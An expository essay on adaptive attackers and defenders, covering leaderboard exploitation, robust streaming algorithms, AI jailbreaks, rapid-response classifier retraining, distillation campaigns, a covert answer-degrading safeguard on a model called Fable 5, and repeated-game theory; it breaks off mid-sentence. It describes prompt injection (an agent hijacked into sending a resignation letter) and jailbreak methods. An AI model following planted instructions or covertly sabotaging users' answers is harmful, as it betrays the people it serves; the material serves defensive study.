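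| Entry A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Entry B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Entry C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Majority | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Three entries will not always combine this well, but the method is reliable with many entries. With 4,000 hidden labels, a random entry gets about 2,000 right, give or take 32. Entries that score above 2,000 average about 2,025, so each of their answers has a 50.6 percent chance of being right. A majority vote across hundreds of these entries is much more accurate than a single one.

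| Random entries submitted | Expected score of the majority vote |
|---|---|
| 100 | 53.6% |
| 400 | 57.1% |
| 1,600 | 63.9% |

The gain over 50 percent is roughly 0.23 × √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of entries and *n* is the number of hidden labels, as long as *k* is well below *n*. Quadrupling the number of entries therefore doubles the gain.

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack in a contest with 4,000 labels for the leaderboard and 8,000 for a separate test. The attack climbed the leaderboard, but its final entry did no better than a coin toss on the separate test, so the climb did not reflect skill at prediction. Kaggle's rounding of scores to five decimal places did not stop the attack, which needs scores accurate only to about 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of leaderboard labels, or 0.016 in this case.

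Some scoring rules reveal even more. Many contests require contestants to submit probabilities and penalize confident errors more heavily. A contestant can choose probabilities for several examples so that every combination of labels produces a different score, then work out all of those labels from the score of a single entry. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (2017) reports a test of this kind of attack in a real Kaggle contest. The attack reached fourth place out of 848 in the first stage, without anyone downloading the data.

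### Publishing only clear improvements

Contest organizers often limit the number of entries and round the scores. Blum and Hardt proposed a different rule, called the Ladder. The organizer chooses a step, η, and updates the leaderboard only when an entry's error rate is more than η below the last published one.

Suppose the leaderboard shows an error of 0.40 and the step, the improvement required to update it, is 0.02. An entry with an error of 0.39 leaves the published figure unchanged, as does one with an error of 0.70, so the contestant can't tell these two results apart. An entry with an error of 0.36 changes the figure to 0.36.

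The rule leaves the majority-vote attack with few entries to combine. Among 1,000 random entries, only seven or eight on average beat all the earlier ones, and fewer do so by a margin. Under ordinary scoring, the contestant could combine about 500 above-average entries.

### Counting the possible histories

Blum and Hardt also proved that the Ladder limits every possible attack. They did this by counting the different ways a contest could go.

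If the contestant follows a fixed strategy, the scores published so far determine the next entry. Before the contest, one could in principle list every entry the contestant might submit, one for each possible history of published scores. The list does not depend on the hidden labels, so ordinary statistics apply to it. An entry's true error is the error its method would have on unlimited new data. For any single entry on the list, the chance that its error on *n* hidden examples differs from its true error by more than ε is at most 2*e*^(−2ε²*n*). The chance that this happens to at least one entry is at most that bound times the length of the list.

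The length of the list therefore determines how many hidden examples the organizer needs. If every entry gets a yes-or-no answer, each answer doubles the number of histories, and 1,000 entries give about 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Under the Ladder, a history consists only of when the published error changed and what it changed to. The error starts at 1 or below and falls by about η each time, so it can change only about 1/η times. Blum and Hardt show that there are at most 2^*B* possibilities, where

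*B* = (1/η + 2) × log₂(4*k*/η).

For 1,000 entries and a step of 0.1, *B* is about 184. The table shows how many hidden examples are enough to be 99 percent sure that luck never shifts an entry's error by more than 10 percentage points.

| Feedback on 1,000 entries | Length of the list | Hidden examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| None until the end | 1,000 | 610 |
| Ladder with a step of 0.1 | 2¹⁸⁴ | 6,600 |
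| Yes or no for every entry | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 34,900 |

The organizer still has to choose the step. A large step means fewer visible changes and less leakage, but the published figure becomes less precise, because it can lag behind the best entry by about η. Leakage adds an error of roughly 1/√(η*n*), so the two are about equal when η is *n*^(−1/3). With a step of about that size, Blum and Hardt's bound is

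leaderboard error ≤ *C* × (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3),

with high probability. The leaderboard error is the largest gap, at any point in the contest, between the published figure and the true error of the best entry so far, and *C* is a constant. The number of entries now appears only inside a logarithm, whereas under ordinary scoring the error can grow like √(*k*/*n*). No method can get below about √(log *k*/*n*), even if contestants choose all their entries in advance.

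### Does the leak matter in practice?

Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 entries from a Kaggle contest on photo quality under a version of the Ladder that sets its own step. The ranking hardly changed, and the few swaps in the top ten were not statistically significant. An honest contestant therefore loses little under the Ladder. But the contest's original scores had shown little sign of being misleading, so the replay could not be used to measure how much the Ladder helps.

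*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle contests and found little evidence of serious overfitting to the public leaderboard. Blum and Hardt had suggested a reason, which is that contestants who pay attention only to clear improvements over their previous best are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves. The attack shows that a contestant could exploit the leaderboard, but most are trying to build a model that works.

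Tests that stay in use for years carry more risk. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organizers of the ARC Prize, an AI reasoning contest, acknowledged this risk after reporting about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024.

### Ways around the Ladder

A contestant can open more accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that if each account has its own Ladder, the number of hidden examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt instead propose running one Ladder for each place in the ranking, so it doesn't matter who submitted an entry. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder is also weak when there are few hidden examples.

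*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) describes a way to keep the Ladder giving feedback. A contestant who already knows some of the labels deliberately gets them wrong at first, then corrects a few in each new entry while guessing the unknown labels at random. Each entry beats the last by more than the step, so the organizer publishes its score. The contestant subtracts the planned improvement and learns how well the random guesses did.

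Hardt's remedy is to add random noise both to the comparison and to the published score. Attackers could average out noise in spam filters and encrypted connections by repeating a test, but under the Ladder they usually can't, because resubmitting an entry doesn't beat the record and so produces no new score. Noise improves the guaranteed error from about *n*^(−1/3) to about *n*^(−2/5). For 100,000 hidden examples, that is a reduction from 0.022 to 0.010, ignoring constants and logarithms. In Hardt's simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√*n* mostly neutralized the majority vote. With 4,000 examples, that is almost five percentage points, which honest contestants would notice.

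Hardt also showed that further progress would be difficult, because a much better leaderboard would provide a better way to answer every question accurately, not just to track the best entry, and nobody knew how to do that. Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026) present such a method, with a computer-checked proof, in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*. To answer *k* questions to within α, it needs about √*k*/α + 1/α² examples, compared with √*k*/α² for the earlier method. For 10,000 questions and an accuracy of 0.01, that is about 20,000 examples instead of a million, again leaving out constants and logarithms.

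Leaderboards with several criteria are harder to protect. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) considers tests that score AI models on many tasks and let users decide how much each task counts. An entry that is mediocre overall may still be the best for a user with particular priorities. Many more entries can therefore set a record and change what the organizer publishes. With a fixed number of criteria, the number of hidden examples needed grows like log *k*. Once the number of criteria is a large enough multiple of log *k*, the number of examples needed grows like √*k*.

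Allouah and Duchi attacked copies of four language-model benchmarks by sending each question to one of two models at random, then combining the assignments that scored best by chance through majority vote. When the leaderboard revealed only new records in overall score, the final entry ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in an average of 48.5 percent of trials. This average was 95.2 percent when the leaderboard revealed the task scores of every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task.

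On one benchmark, requiring an improvement of more than half a percentage point cut these false wins from 56 to 8.4 percent with the single score, but only from 93.2 to 66.8 percent with task scores. Larger margins also blocked real improvements.

### Switching to a fresh copy

The same approach protects programs that must keep answering a question while an adversary chooses their input. Suppose an internet router has to estimate how many different addresses have contacted it but has too little memory to list them all. It could choose 1 percent of all possible addresses at random, count only those, and multiply by 100. An adversary who sees the estimate can send one new address at a time and note which ones raise it. The others are outside the sample, so the adversary can then send thousands of them without changing the estimate.

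*A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues, 2020) builds on the fact that an approximate answer rarely has to change. It defines the *flip number* as the most times the true answer can change by more than a chosen percentage, over all the inputs the program might receive. A count that rises from one to a million without ever falling can grow by 10 percent at most 144 times, even if the router handles billions of messages.

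Their method, called sketch switching, runs many copies of the program, each with its own random choices:

1. Every copy processes all the input, but only one copy is active.
2. The program keeps publishing the same answer as long as it is close enough to the active copy's estimate.
3. When the two differ too much, the program publishes the active copy's estimate, retires that copy and activates the next.

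Before a copy's estimate is published, the adversary has seen only answers from earlier copies, which reveal nothing about the new copy's random choices. The adversary's input up to that point is therefore independent of those choices, so the copy is as accurate as it would be on input fixed in advance. The published estimate may reveal something about that copy, but the copy is not used again. The number of copies needed is the flip number, calculated with a tolerance about eight times finer than the accuracy of the published answer.

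Ben-Eliezer and colleagues also give a version with a single, much more reliable copy. They count possible histories to prove that it works, much as Blum and Hardt did.

Other researchers later reduced the number of copies to roughly the square root of the flip number by combining the copies' answers with noise that hides each copy's random choices. For some problems, no method can do much better. If items can also leave the count, an adversary can add and remove the same item repeatedly, making the flip number as large as the number of messages. *Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a program can handle this case without memory proportional to the number of possible items, which many researchers had believed necessary. Its method introduces new random choices partway through and consults the old ones as little as possible.

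### From contests to filters

The number of visible changes to a defense can limit what an attacker learns, however many probes they send, so it helps security teams to release new spam rules together. Sketch switching also suggests preparing a replacement detector before an attacker works out the current one, and choosing it in a way they can't predict from earlier responses.

The Ladder's margin is much harder to copy in a spam filter. If a contest ignores an improvement of half a percentage point, one contestant has to wait for recognition. Contestants gain nothing by staying below the margin, because all they want is the published score. Spam that stays below a filter's margin still arrives. If a filter ignores a new trick until it reaches 1 percent of mail, a provider handling 10 million messages a day could deliver almost 100,000 copies of it daily, and a spammer who discovered the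 margin could use many tricks and keep each one below it.

The proofs also assume a guarantee that no spam filter has, because sketch switching starts with a program that is already accurate on any input chosen in advance. If none of the spare detectors checks for a particular trick, switching between them will not stop it.

Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, describe a network monitor that blocks or slows suspicious traffic and an adversary who responds by spreading the traffic more thinly. Sketch switching can keep the monitor's estimates correct, but the adversary can still learn how much traffic triggers a response and send slightly less.

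## Safeguards on AI models

People who misuse AI models can also watch which requests get through and adjust their next one. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their models on their own computers, so they can change a defense without sending users anything to analyze. They often do this in response to a *jailbreak*, a way of asking that gets a model to produce something its safeguards should block. They can adjust their filters, ban accounts or train the model further.

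### What users see when a safeguard changes

Filters are the quickest safeguards to change. Most are smaller AI models, called classifiers, that read requests, answers or both and block anything that looks dangerous. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a first version that withstood thousands of hours of attacks by invited testers but refused too many harmless requests. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percent.

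When a provider retrains a filter, an attacker may find that a request that used to work now fails. How much more they learn depends on how the provider reports the block. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, a blocked request in the company's apps goes to an older model, and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect their own software get a refusal with a category that explains it. An honest developer can use the category to decide what to do next, but an attacker can use it to learn which filter stopped them, which is more than the yes or no that Lowd and Meek's spammer received.

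A banned user knows about the ban but may not know what caused it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. By its count, they collected over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. Resellers supplied access and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers.

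At that scale, losing an account matters little, and the operator can compare the banned accounts with the survivors, much as a cheat developer can. MiniMax, one of the copiers, also adapted quickly, redirecting nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic detected that campaign while it was still running and followed it through to the launch of MiniMax's own model. Anthropic doesn't say whether it let the campaign continue in order to watch it.

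Further training changes the model itself. Users may see a new version number, or may only notice that the model answers the same question differently. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such an update to a browser with a built-in agent, which can read pages and send e-mails for its user. In a prompt injection attack, somebody plants instructions in a page or message, hoping the agent will obey them instead of the user. OpenAI trained an AI attacker to look for such attacks. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent instead sent the user's boss a resignation letter.

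OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacks that had worked and gave the new version to all Atlas users. After each simulated attempt, OpenAI's own attacker had received a full record of the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders. Because an internal search prompted the update, outside attackers could not tell from its date whether OpenAI had noticed them. They could infer more from the timing of updates if OpenAI responded in the same way to attacks it saw in the wild, which it also plans to do. The company gives no figure for how much safer the new version was, and it expects attackers to keep adapting.

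### The case for speed

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) made an early case in *Rapid Response* for fixing jailbreaks quickly instead of trying to build a filter that nobody could get past. They noted that attackers had publicly broken many published defenses within hours of release.

Their experiment used six known families of jailbreak and three language models, each behind a filter that checked incoming requests.

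1. The researchers gave the defense one successful example from each family.
2. They asked another language model to write 1,000 variations on each example, aimed at different harmful requests.
3. They trained the filter on the examples and variations, together with an equal number of harmless requests.
4. They tested it on new attacks from the same families, and on modified versions it had not seen.

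The retrained filter cut the success rate of familiar attacks by a factor of more than 240 and of modified attacks by a factor of more than 15. Much of this reduction came from the variations. When the researchers trained the filter on the examples alone, attacks succeeded 12 percent of the time across both tests, compared with about 1.3 percent when they used all the variations. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

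Peng and colleagues also tried a narrower response, having a language model write text-matching rules from the same material. The rules cut the familiar attacks by a factor of more than 15 but were much less effective against the modified ones. The more general update therefore protected better against attackers who make small changes, and it was also harder for outsiders to interpret.

However, the researchers had chosen the modifications in advance. Nobody saw the new filter and then looked for a way around it, so the experiment has the same gap as Lowd and Meek's test of retraining on spam. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that attackers who knew the method might be able to exploit its weaknesses, and left the question to later research.

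Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test closer to real use. The company took about 16,000 prompts that people had written while attacking an earlier filter and split them by date. After it trained a filter on variations of the earlier half, the attacks' success rate on the later half fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. The attackers themselves had chosen how the later prompts differed from the earlier ones, but they wrote them against the old filter, so they weren't reacting to the update either.

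If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 189 attempts instead of 9 to get one through. Bans also become more effective. If the provider bans an account after ten blocked attempts, the attacker would use about 19 accounts instead of one.

Training the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours. Deploying it could take days, and Anthropic expected a typical fix to take one to ten days in total. Most of the delay therefore comes from testing and release. Testing is useful because the new filter also raised more false alarms, which went from 17.9 to 21.5 percent on one set of advanced biology questions. Anthropic thought that adding more harmless biology to the training data would correct this.

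The company was most worried about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly any question in a dangerous field. It predicted that a highly effective, publicly known one would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Let *D* be the number of days it takes to fix a jailbreak and *M* the number of days from the fix until the next one appears. The share of time with a working jailbreak is then

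*D* / (*D* + *M*).

If Anthropic fixes each jailbreak in one day and the next takes four days to appear, a jailbreak works one day in five. If a fix takes ten days, the next jailbreak has to take 40 days to appear for the share to stay at one day in five, or 90 days for it to be one in ten. The prediction therefore depends on jailbreaks being rare as well as on Anthropic fixing them quickly.

A public challenge gave some evidence that few people could get past an AI model's filter on all of its questions. Of 339 people who got past the filter on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, only four managed all eight, after an average of about 50 hours. A grader told those four how good their answers were, and on the sixth question they needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback, which a criminal would not have. However, the filters that Anthropic deployed were smaller and tuned to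 raise fewer false alarms, so they may have been easier to beat than the one in the challenge.

Anthropic also pays people to report jailbreaks. In 2025 it offered between $1,500 and $26,000, and the top reward works out at $520 an hour for 50 hours of work. A reported jailbreak gives the company the same warning as a successful attack, without the harm. The reward has to compete with what a criminal would pay, so Anthropic said it would watch black markets and might raise its rewards. Anthropic (2025) limited one of these programs to invited researchers so that it could respond to them promptly.

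Rapid response can't help if a single answer does the damage, so Peng and colleagues thought it was best suited to cases where each failure does little harm. Anthropic assumes that someone trying to build a biological or chemical weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which would leave time to notice and respond. It accepts that its safeguards protect less well against anyone who needs only a little help.

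### An update under pressure

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls on it. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the model's cybersecurity safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched the model off for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and it restored the model on 1 July. The new classifier also blocked more harmless coding and debugging than the old one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, so the bypass had given attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere.

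The 99 percent figure is for a technique the company already knew about, so it is comparable to Peng and colleagues' result for familiar attacks. The protection against modified attacks may be weaker.

Fable 5 had another protection against people testing the filter. Anthropic had set its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin. An attacker who finds the edge of the filter and gets slightly past it will usually reach only harmless or borderline material. However, honest programmers run into the margin much more often than attackers do.

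After the relaunch, Anthropic published a detailed list of the cybersecurity work that the classifiers should block or allow, and warned that the list might change. It also drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. A technique that is already public gets the highest score on the last measure, while one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can get zero. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic says it will start to deploy preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock.

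The scale estimates *h*, the daily harm from leaving a defense unchanged. It doesn't include what attackers might learn from the fix. This omission is reasonable for the worst jailbreaks, where the harm would far outweigh what attackers learn, but it means the scale doesn't help with deciding when to fix minor ones that could wait for a larger update.

### A hidden safeguard and its reversal

Fable 5 originally had one safeguard that users couldn't see. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, reproduced the passage describing it from the first version of the model's system card, a 319-page safety document. If someone asked for help building the most advanced AI models, Anthropic would make the answer less useful without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. It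 wanted to avoid speeding up developers willing to break its terms of service.

Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open AI models, calling the policy "appalling", and policy researcher Dean Ball calling it "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologized the day after the release and said it would make the safeguard visible. Blocked requests would go to the older model with a notice, as already happened for cybersecurity and biology.

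Anthropic also explained why it had hidden the safeguard. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust," it said in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Making them robust takes time, but the company could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false alarms.

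If attackers can't see where the filter begins, the provider needs a smaller margin around it, and the filter catches fewer honest users. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false alarms. But honest users can't challenge a restriction they don't know about. This is also true in online games, but AI users may also rely on the bad answer instead of trying another tool. The announcement also gave everyone who works on AI a reason to distrust any disappointing answer from Fable 5.

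A careful competitor might have detected the safeguard anyway. Suppose the competitor keeps 100 test problems on the restricted subject, and the model normally solves about 80. Luck typically moves the score by about four, so a fall to 60 would be obvious, but a fall to 75 could easily be chance. A safeguard therefore has to be mild to escape notice, which means it won't hinder the competitor much.

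Hiding a defensive response may work better against distillation, because the copier gets feedback late. In a threat report, Google describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to copy the reasoning of its Gemini model. Google recognized the campaign in real time and protected the model's internal reasoning. TechInformed reports that the company also uses defenses intended to make a model trained on Gemini's answers perform worse. A copier might discover this only after paying to train the new model, and would then have to work out which answers caused the problem.

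Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was developing similar measures to make answers less useful to anyone trying to copy its models, without affecting legitimate customers. But Fable 5's distillation filter is one of those that notify the user. None of these companies describes deliberately delaying action, as Riot does with some bans.

### What retraining reveals about the training data

When a provider trains a model on recent attacks, the difference between the old model and the new one can reveal something about those examples. A very simple model shows why. Suppose a website estimates the price of a flat as the average of 99 past sales, which is $200,000. It adds one more sale and the estimate rises to $203,000. Anyone who saw both estimates and knows the number of sales can calculate the new price:

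100 × $203,000 − 99 × $200,000 = $500,000.

If the website had added ten sales at once, the same method would give only their average. If it rounded its estimates to the nearest $10,000, the change would be invisible.

A neural network has no such simple formula, but an attacker can train a second network to work backwards. In *Updates-Leak* (2019), Ahmed Salem and colleagues put the same questions to a model before and after an update. The encoder in their attack network condensed the differences between the two sets of answers, and the decoder turned the result into a guess about the new data. They trained the attack on their own models, which they could update with examples they knew.

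The attack had four versions. When the update contained a single example, one version inferred its label and another reconstructed the example itself. When it contained several, a third estimated the proportion with each label and a fourth tried to reconstruct them all. The attacks needed only the model's answers, but these included a probability for every possible label, which is more detail than most AI providers give. A chatbot returns text, and a filter may reveal only whether it blocked a request.

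Later researchers looked inside the models instead. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied models fine-tuned, or trained further, on a single narrow subject. The researchers gave the original and fine-tuned models the same text, unrelated to that subject, and recorded their activations, the numbers a network computes as it reads. They then subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, using only the first few words or word fragments of each text. When they added this difference back into the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote, the model produced text resembling its fine-tuning data.

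The effect appeared in three families of models, which ranged from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). An AI agent that could examine the differences was much better at identifying the subject of the fine-tuning than agents that could only question the model. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the traces.

| | *Updates-Leak* | *Narrow Finetuning* |
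|---|---|---|
| What the observer compares | Answers to the same questions | Internal activations on the same text |
| Access needed | The model's answers, with probabilities | The weights of both models |
| What it can reveal | Labels and approximate examples | The subject and style of the training data |
| What makes it harder | Larger updates, less detailed answers | Mixing in unrelated text |

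The second method therefore mainly threatens models whose weights anyone can download. Their developers can't withdraw old copies, so an attacker can keep the version from before a safety update and compare it with the new one, as with a software patch. When a provider keeps its weights private, attackers can compare only the model's answers. These providers also change models, filters and instructions at different times, so outsiders have difficulty telling which change caused a difference in the answers.

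Neither study tested a provider's safety filter, so it is unclear how much a rapid update would reveal. A filter trained only on a few recent attacks would resemble the narrow fine-tuning that left the clearest traces. Peng and colleagues' method should leak less about individuals, because it mixes harmless requests with the attacks and adds up to 1,000 artificial examples for each real one. An attacker who recovered anything would probably learn which kind of jailbreak the provider had noticed, not the words of the user who sent it.

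## What game theory says about when to act and how fast to adapt

A provider that retrains a filter can rarely tell how much attackers learned from the change. Game theorists can calculate this in a model because they specify what each side knows, sees and wants. Three such models bear on how soon to act and how quickly to adapt, and their results seem at first to conflict. In one, a player with secret knowledge may do best never to use it. In another, a defender who updates faster than the attackers can leave both sides better off. In the third, a defender who reacts to every attack, in full view of the attacker, can do almost as well as one who knew the best fixed defense from the start.

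### Using a secret gives it away

In the threshold model of wartime secrets, the chance that a secret survived being used was fixed. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler instead studied an opponent who watches and draws conclusions, in reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency between 1966 and 1968. Sorin, in *Reviews and Comments*, recalls that the reports were often cited but very hard to obtain until Aumann and Maschler published them as a book in 1995.

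*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) explains the theory with small numerical examples, one of which can be told as a burglary. A building has two doors, one with a faulty lock that nobody repairs. The thief knows which door it is, but the guard knows only that the two are equally likely. Every night the thief tries one door and the guard watches one. The thief gains 1 by trying the faulty door while the guard is at the other, and otherwise gains nothing. The next morning, a recording shows the guard which door the thief tried, but not whether it opened. The guard loses whatever the thief gains, and both care only about their average result over a very long run of nights.

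| Thief's gain | A faulty, guard at B | A faulty, guard at A | B faulty, guard at B | B faulty, guard at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief tries A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thief tries B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A thief who goes straight to the faulty door gains 1/2 on average the first night, because the guard has to guess. After that the guard knows which lock is faulty and stands there every night, so the thief gains nothing more. A thief who ignores the secret and picks a door by coin toss every night gains 1/4 a night on average, wherever the guard stands, and the guard learns nothing. Compared with going straight to the faulty door, tossing a coin gains less in total over one night, the same over two, and more over three or more.

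Now let *p* be the probability, in the guard's mind, that lock A is the faulty one. Let *u*(*p*) be the most the thief can be sure of gaining per night while ignoring the secret. If the thief tries door A with probability *x*, the average gain is *xp* against a guard who stays at B and (1 − *x*)(1 − *p*) against one who stays at A. The thief does best by making the two equal, which means *x* = 1 − *p*, and so

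*u*(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*).

The thief could also give the guard a hint that moves the guard's belief from 0.5 to either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal chances, and ignore the secret from then on. Since *u*(0.3) and *u*(0.7) are both 0.21, the thief would get 0.21 a night instead of 0.25. Every hint lowers the thief's average payoff, because a straight line between any two points on the graph of *p*(1 − *p*) lies below the curve.

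If the signs of the payoffs are reversed, the company should use what it knows, even though doing so reveals it. Suppose a company has two servers and knows which one has a flaw, but the attackers don't. Every day the company stores a valuable file on one server and the attackers attack one. The company loses 1 if they attack the flawed server while the file is on it. If the company ignores what it knows, it can hold its average loss to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the first server is the flawed one. That is 1/4 when the two servers are equally likely to be flawed. If it instead puts the file on the sound server every day, it loses nothing. The attackers soon work out which server has the flaw, but this doesn't help them because the file is never there.

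### The string over the graph

Aumann and Maschler's theorem covers both examples and everything between them. A function is concave if its graph never dips below a straight line joining two of its points. In the long run, the informed player's secret is worth exactly the height, at *p*, of the smallest concave function that is nowhere below *u*. The graph of this function is like a string pulled tight over the graph of *u*. The thief's graph is a hill, so the string lies along it. The company's graph is a valley that starts and ends at zero, so the string runs straight across at zero.

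The informed player can always reach the string. If a hint moves the opponent's belief to *q* with probability *λ* and to *r* otherwise, the average of the two beliefs has to be the old one:

*λq* + (1 − *λ*)*r* = *p*.

The informed player can produce any pair of beliefs that satisfies this equation by choosing how often to send each hint in each case. Ignoring the secret afterwards then yields *λu*(*q*) + (1 − *λ*)*u*(*r*), a point on the straight line joining the values of *u* at *q* and *r*.

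The upper limit exists because a player can't keep changing an opponent's belief forever. To gain more than *u*, a player must base their actions on the secret, which shifts the opponent's belief. Over the whole game, the squared changes in the guard's belief add up to at most *p*(1 − *p*) on average, or 0.25 in the burglary. The thief can therefore shift that belief by ten percentage points or more on at most 25 nights on average, however long the game lasts, and after that is in effect ignoring the secret.

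The best policy was to reveal nothing in the burglary example and everything in the company example. In Renault's remaining example, it is to reveal only part of the information. The informed player chooses Top, which "matches" state *a*, or Bottom, which matches state *b*. The opponent has three options. They can prepare for *a*, losing nothing if the state is *a* and 4 if it is *b*. They can prepare for *b*, losing 4 if the state is *a* and nothing if it is *b*. Or they can hedge, losing 2 if the informed player's choice matches the state and gaining 2 if it doesn't.

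Suppose the two states are equally likely. The informed player picks a row at the start, matching it to the state with some chosen probability, and never changes it. The opponent chooses whichever of the two sensible replies gives the smaller loss.

| Chance that the row matches the state | Cost of preparing for the state it suggests | Cost of hedging | What the opponent pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (reveals nothing) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
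| 75% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 100% (reveals everything) | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A player gains nothing by hiding the secret completely or by using it openly. If the player's choice correctly indicates the secret three times in four, the opponent is too uncertain to prepare but knows too much to hedge safely. The Admiralty acted on some decrypts and let others pass, which was closer to this mixture than to either extreme.

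The guard also has to know the thief's strategy to form a belief from the thief's choices, and the thief can bluff. Aumann and Maschler found a rule for the uninformed player, here the guard, that doesn't require this knowledge and works against any strategy, including bluffs. For each possible state, the guard tracks the total they would have lost so far if that state were the true one, then adjusts their play to keep every total from growing too large.

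### How long is the long run?

The theorem applies to patient players. For a game of *n* stages, Sorin shows that the informed player can gain at most *C*/√*n* per stage more than the long-run value, where *C* depends on the game. Making the game four times as long halves that limit. The extra gain can be large in a short game, as in the burglary example, where the secret is worth twice its long-run value over one night.

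*The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan, 2025) extends part of the theorem to other long-run goals, such as keeping the frequency of successes above some threshold. For any goal that no finite number of stages can affect, the most the informed player can guarantee is still the height of the string, and that player needs to reveal information only once, at the very beginning. However, the opponent may no longer be able to hold them to that amount, so the game may have no single value. The result also doesn't cover players who discount the future. Aumann and Maschler's original strategies still work nearly as well for such players if they are patient enough, but a navy that may lose the war this winter can't be that patient.

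The lock also stays faulty forever, whereas armies change their codes and software companies fix flaws. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019) covers games whose secret state can change during play. In one of its examples, *u*(*p*) is again *p*(1 − *p*), and the informed player again has no reason to reveal anything. Working out the best strategy for a particular game is a separate task, and Gilpin and Sandholm (2008) noted that nobody had studied algorithms for it in the forty years since the theory began.

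### The slower side leads

The thief and the guard each make one choice a night, but spammers and spam filters can work at very different speeds. The difference in speed affects which of them has to anticipate the other.

In a Stackelberg game, a *leader* commits to a choice and a *follower* responds to it, so a sensible leader chooses with the response in mind. Researchers who study people gaming an algorithm usually treat the algorithm's owner as the leader. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that the roles depend on who updates more often.

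The paper's example is a spam filter. If the filter stays in place for many months, spammers do best by writing whatever gets past it, so the owner is the leader and should choose the filter with this in mind. If the owner instead retrains the filter every couple of hours while the spammers change their messages once a week, a message designed for Monday morning's filter faces a different one by the afternoon. The week's clicks then depend almost entirely on how the filter reacts. The spammers, now the slower side, have become the leaders and should look for the message that provokes the reaction least harmful to them.

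Zrnic and colleagues prove that if the defender updates much more slowly than the attackers, learning brings both sides to the outcome of the game in which the defender leads. If the defender updates much faster, they reach the outcome of the game in which the attackers lead. Neither side needs to know the other's goals. The attackers only have to learn well enough that, on average, they eventually do as well as they would have by sticking with the best single choice in hindsight.

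Their other, more surprising main theorem concerns logistic regression, a standard method that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. People who should get a negative result can alter their features, up to some limit, to raise the probability the classifier assigns them. Under these conditions, neither side is worse off when the attackers lead, and sometimes both are better off.

A simpler case in the same paper, linear regression, shows where the shared benefit comes from. Suppose a platform predicts the quality of sellers from a measure that they can inflate. One honest unit of the measure predicts one unit of quality, and honest values have a variance of 1. If every seller inflates the measure by *m* and the platform gives it a weight of *w*, the platform's extra error is

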